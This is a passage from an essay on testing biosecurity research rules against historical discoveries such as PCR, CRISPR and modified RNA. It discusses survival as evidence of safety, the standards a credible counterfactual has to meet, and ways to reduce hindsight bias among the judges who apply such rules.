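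The record loses most of its value as evidence only if people take their own survival for granted. Among worlds with survivors, the probability of a clean history is 0.91 if research is risky and 0.99 if it is fairly safe, so observing one raises the probability that research is fairly safe only to 52 per cent. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether survival counts as evidence of safety. It seems reasonable to count it, since survival is more likely in a safer world, but philosophers still argue about how to reason from one's own existence.

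The dispute makes little difference to a verdict on PCR or CRISPR, because the first step in a test is to determine whether a rule would have blocked them. It matters more for critics who argue that rules are unnecessary because biology has gone decades without a catastrophe. That record provides almost no evidence about extinction if Ćirković and colleagues are right, and some if Thomas is right, though a few decades is still a short record for a rare event.

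### What makes a counterfactual credible

A claim that a rule would have prevented the invention of PCR is also a counterfactual. The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out standards for such claims in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). They wanted writers to state exactly what they are changing, change as little known history as possible, keep their assumptions consistent, and spell out the links between cause and effect.

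By these standards, a test in which a US agency stops the Cetus paper in 1985 is better than one in which every government bans nuclear physics in 1935. A single agency could plausibly have stopped one paper. A worldwide ban would have required Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States to cooperate, and a world in which they cooperated would have differed from ours in many other ways. The ban would also have covered the experiments that revealed fission, so a tester who uses it to stop Rabi's work on magnetic resonance can't assume that the Manhattan Project and the rest of wartime physics went ahead as before.

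Spelling out the causal links often makes a dramatic loss look less certain. The claim that blocking the 2005 modified RNA paper would have delayed the COVID-19 vaccines assumes that the researchers would have obeyed the rule, that other scientists would have missed the finding for years, and that the vaccines depended on it. If these have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, each given the ones before it, the probability that all three hold is 27 per cent.

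Those numbers are invented, but a tester can look for evidence about each link. For the third link, a tester could look at the COVID-19 vaccine from the German company CureVac, which used unmodified RNA and was only 48 per cent effective in its 2021 trial. That result suggests that the modification mattered a great deal, but it isn't conclusive, because CureVac used a low dose and new variants of the virus were spreading during the trial.

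Historians of science disagree about how much changing a single event would matter. In a 2008 set of essays on counterfactuals in the journal *Isis*, Peter Bowler argued that without Darwin, scientists would still have accepted evolution, but natural selection would have become important much later. John Henry, writing about the Scientific Revolution, argued that historians of different schools ought to accept that changing particular events would have made no significant difference. If that holds for science in general, any one block would cause only a short delay. But if Bowler is right, a block could change which ideas a field adopts first, and a count of lost years would miss that.

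In an essay in the same set, Steven French asks how historians can identify genuine possibilities in the scientific past. For a blocked discovery, the methods that rivals were already trying are a good place to look. Genentech's artificial insulin genes are a strong case because scientists were building them while the NIH Guidelines held up the groups copying natural genes. There is much less evidence for a general claim that "someone would have found another way."

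Thinking about alternatives can also make hindsight bias worse. Roese and Vohs report that people see the past as less inevitable when they simply imagine another outcome, but that the real outcome can seem more inevitable when they focus on one prominent cause that neatly explains it. A retrospective test invites this mistake because it treats the absence of a rule as the reason a discovery succeeded. A tester should therefore consider how PCR might have failed without any rule or succeeded under one.

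### Do old verdicts apply to new research?

Tetlock and Belkin also thought a good counterfactual should have implications that people can check in other cases. Such checks are difficult when the purpose is to choose a rule for the future, because tools, actors and the pace of research have changed since the landmark discoveries.

Better tools change the verdict of a cumulative rule the most. Such a rule allows the 1973 recombinant DNA work, but that doesn't show whether it would allow a similarly general method today. A rule based only on the experiment itself, such as one that forbids making a pathogen more transmissible, depends less on the date.

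The actors have changed too. A result that saved a state weapons programme a month of work in the 1970s might not have mattered much, but it could matter more today if it removed the main obstacle for a small group, or if an AI system could carry out the remaining steps.

Faster research shortens the delay caused by blocking a discovery, but it may not shorten reviews by human officials. If a rival laboratory once needed two years to repeat a blocked discovery, and research is now ten times as fast, the rival now needs only about ten weeks. A seven-month review, as long as the pause on recombinant DNA, would once have taken less than a third as long as the rival needed. It would now take almost three times as long, and could become the main delay the rule causes.

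Comparisons between rules probably carry over to the present better than verdicts on particular discoveries do. A ban on a whole field will restrict more harmless work than a ban on the dangerous results within it, in 2026 as in 1938. How much more it restricts, and how long the resulting delays last, depend on the state of the field at the time.

### Remedies

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the research that began with his experiments, Fischhoff concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct past perspectives might work. Expertise does not reliably protect against the bias either. According to Roese and Vohs, a 1991 review of the evidence found less bias among experts, but a larger review in 2004 found no relation between expertise and bias.

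Having judges explain how things could have turned out differently is the one method Roese and Vohs found consistently effective against hindsight bias. In a study of physicians who knew a patient's final diagnosis, giving a reason for each possible diagnosis reduced the bias but did not remove it. Someone judging PCR could write down how it might have proved too unreliable to use, and how a weapons programme in the 1980s might have used it. Two or three alternatives are enough, because people who struggle to think of many more may conclude that the real outcome was inevitable.

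Publishing a rule's text, threshold and scoring method before a test begins can keep testers from adjusting the rule to fit the cases. Aiyer and colleagues had two members of their team write separate plans for their experiment, then followed the strictest combination of the two. Two testers could do the same with a rule and its list of weapons, but they would still know about CRISPR when they wrote it. They could instead apply an old rule to discoveries made after it was written, or judge this year's papers now and check the verdicts in 20 years. Judging new papers would remove hindsight almost completely, but the results would come too late for anyone choosing a rule today.

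Restricting judges to documents from the period keeps out memoirs and textbook histories. But someone still has to choose the documents, and knowing the outcome changes which facts seem important. In one version of Fischhoff's first experiment, students rated how relevant it was that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, they gave it 5.78 if they thought the British had won and 4.11 if they thought the Gurkhas had. An archivist who knows that poliovirus was synthesized in 2002 could similarly overrate the relevance of a passing remark about building genes. A mechanical rule, such as including every article on copying DNA from three named journals over two years, would reduce this risk.

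The most direct remedy is to use judges who don't know the outcome, but any biologist would recognise PCR even from a disguised description. Ordinary papers from the same years, which a fair test needs anyway, would be harder to recognise, but the judges would still know how the field as a whole developed. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication report, notes that Groß and colleagues found the bias in 2023 even when people had learned the facts only about other items in the same domain. Judges from outside biology would know less about what came later, but they would also understand less of the science.

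Testers could use obscure papers to measure hindsight bias. They could give three groups of judges the same 1985 file, telling the first group nothing about the outcome, the second that the work led to a vaccine, and the third that it led to a weapon. If 40 per cent of the first group would block the paper, but only 25 per cent of the second and 60 per cent of the third, being told an outcome would have shifted the share by 15 to 20 percentage points in that test. The testers could then treat any verdict on a famous discovery as uncertain by at least that much. They would have to tell the judges afterwards that some of the outcomes were false.

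Any test should report how the judges split, not only what the majority decided. If six out of ten judges say the rule would block modified RNA, reporting only that "the rule blocks it" hides a dispute about the wording that people choosing a rule need to know about. Agreement is harder to interpret, because judges who know the outcome may all lean the same way. In Fischhoff's first experiment, just over 70 per cent of the students who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than the average among those who had not. Ten biologists who agree that a reviewer in 1985 would have passed PCR might be right, or they might all be influenced by what they know now.
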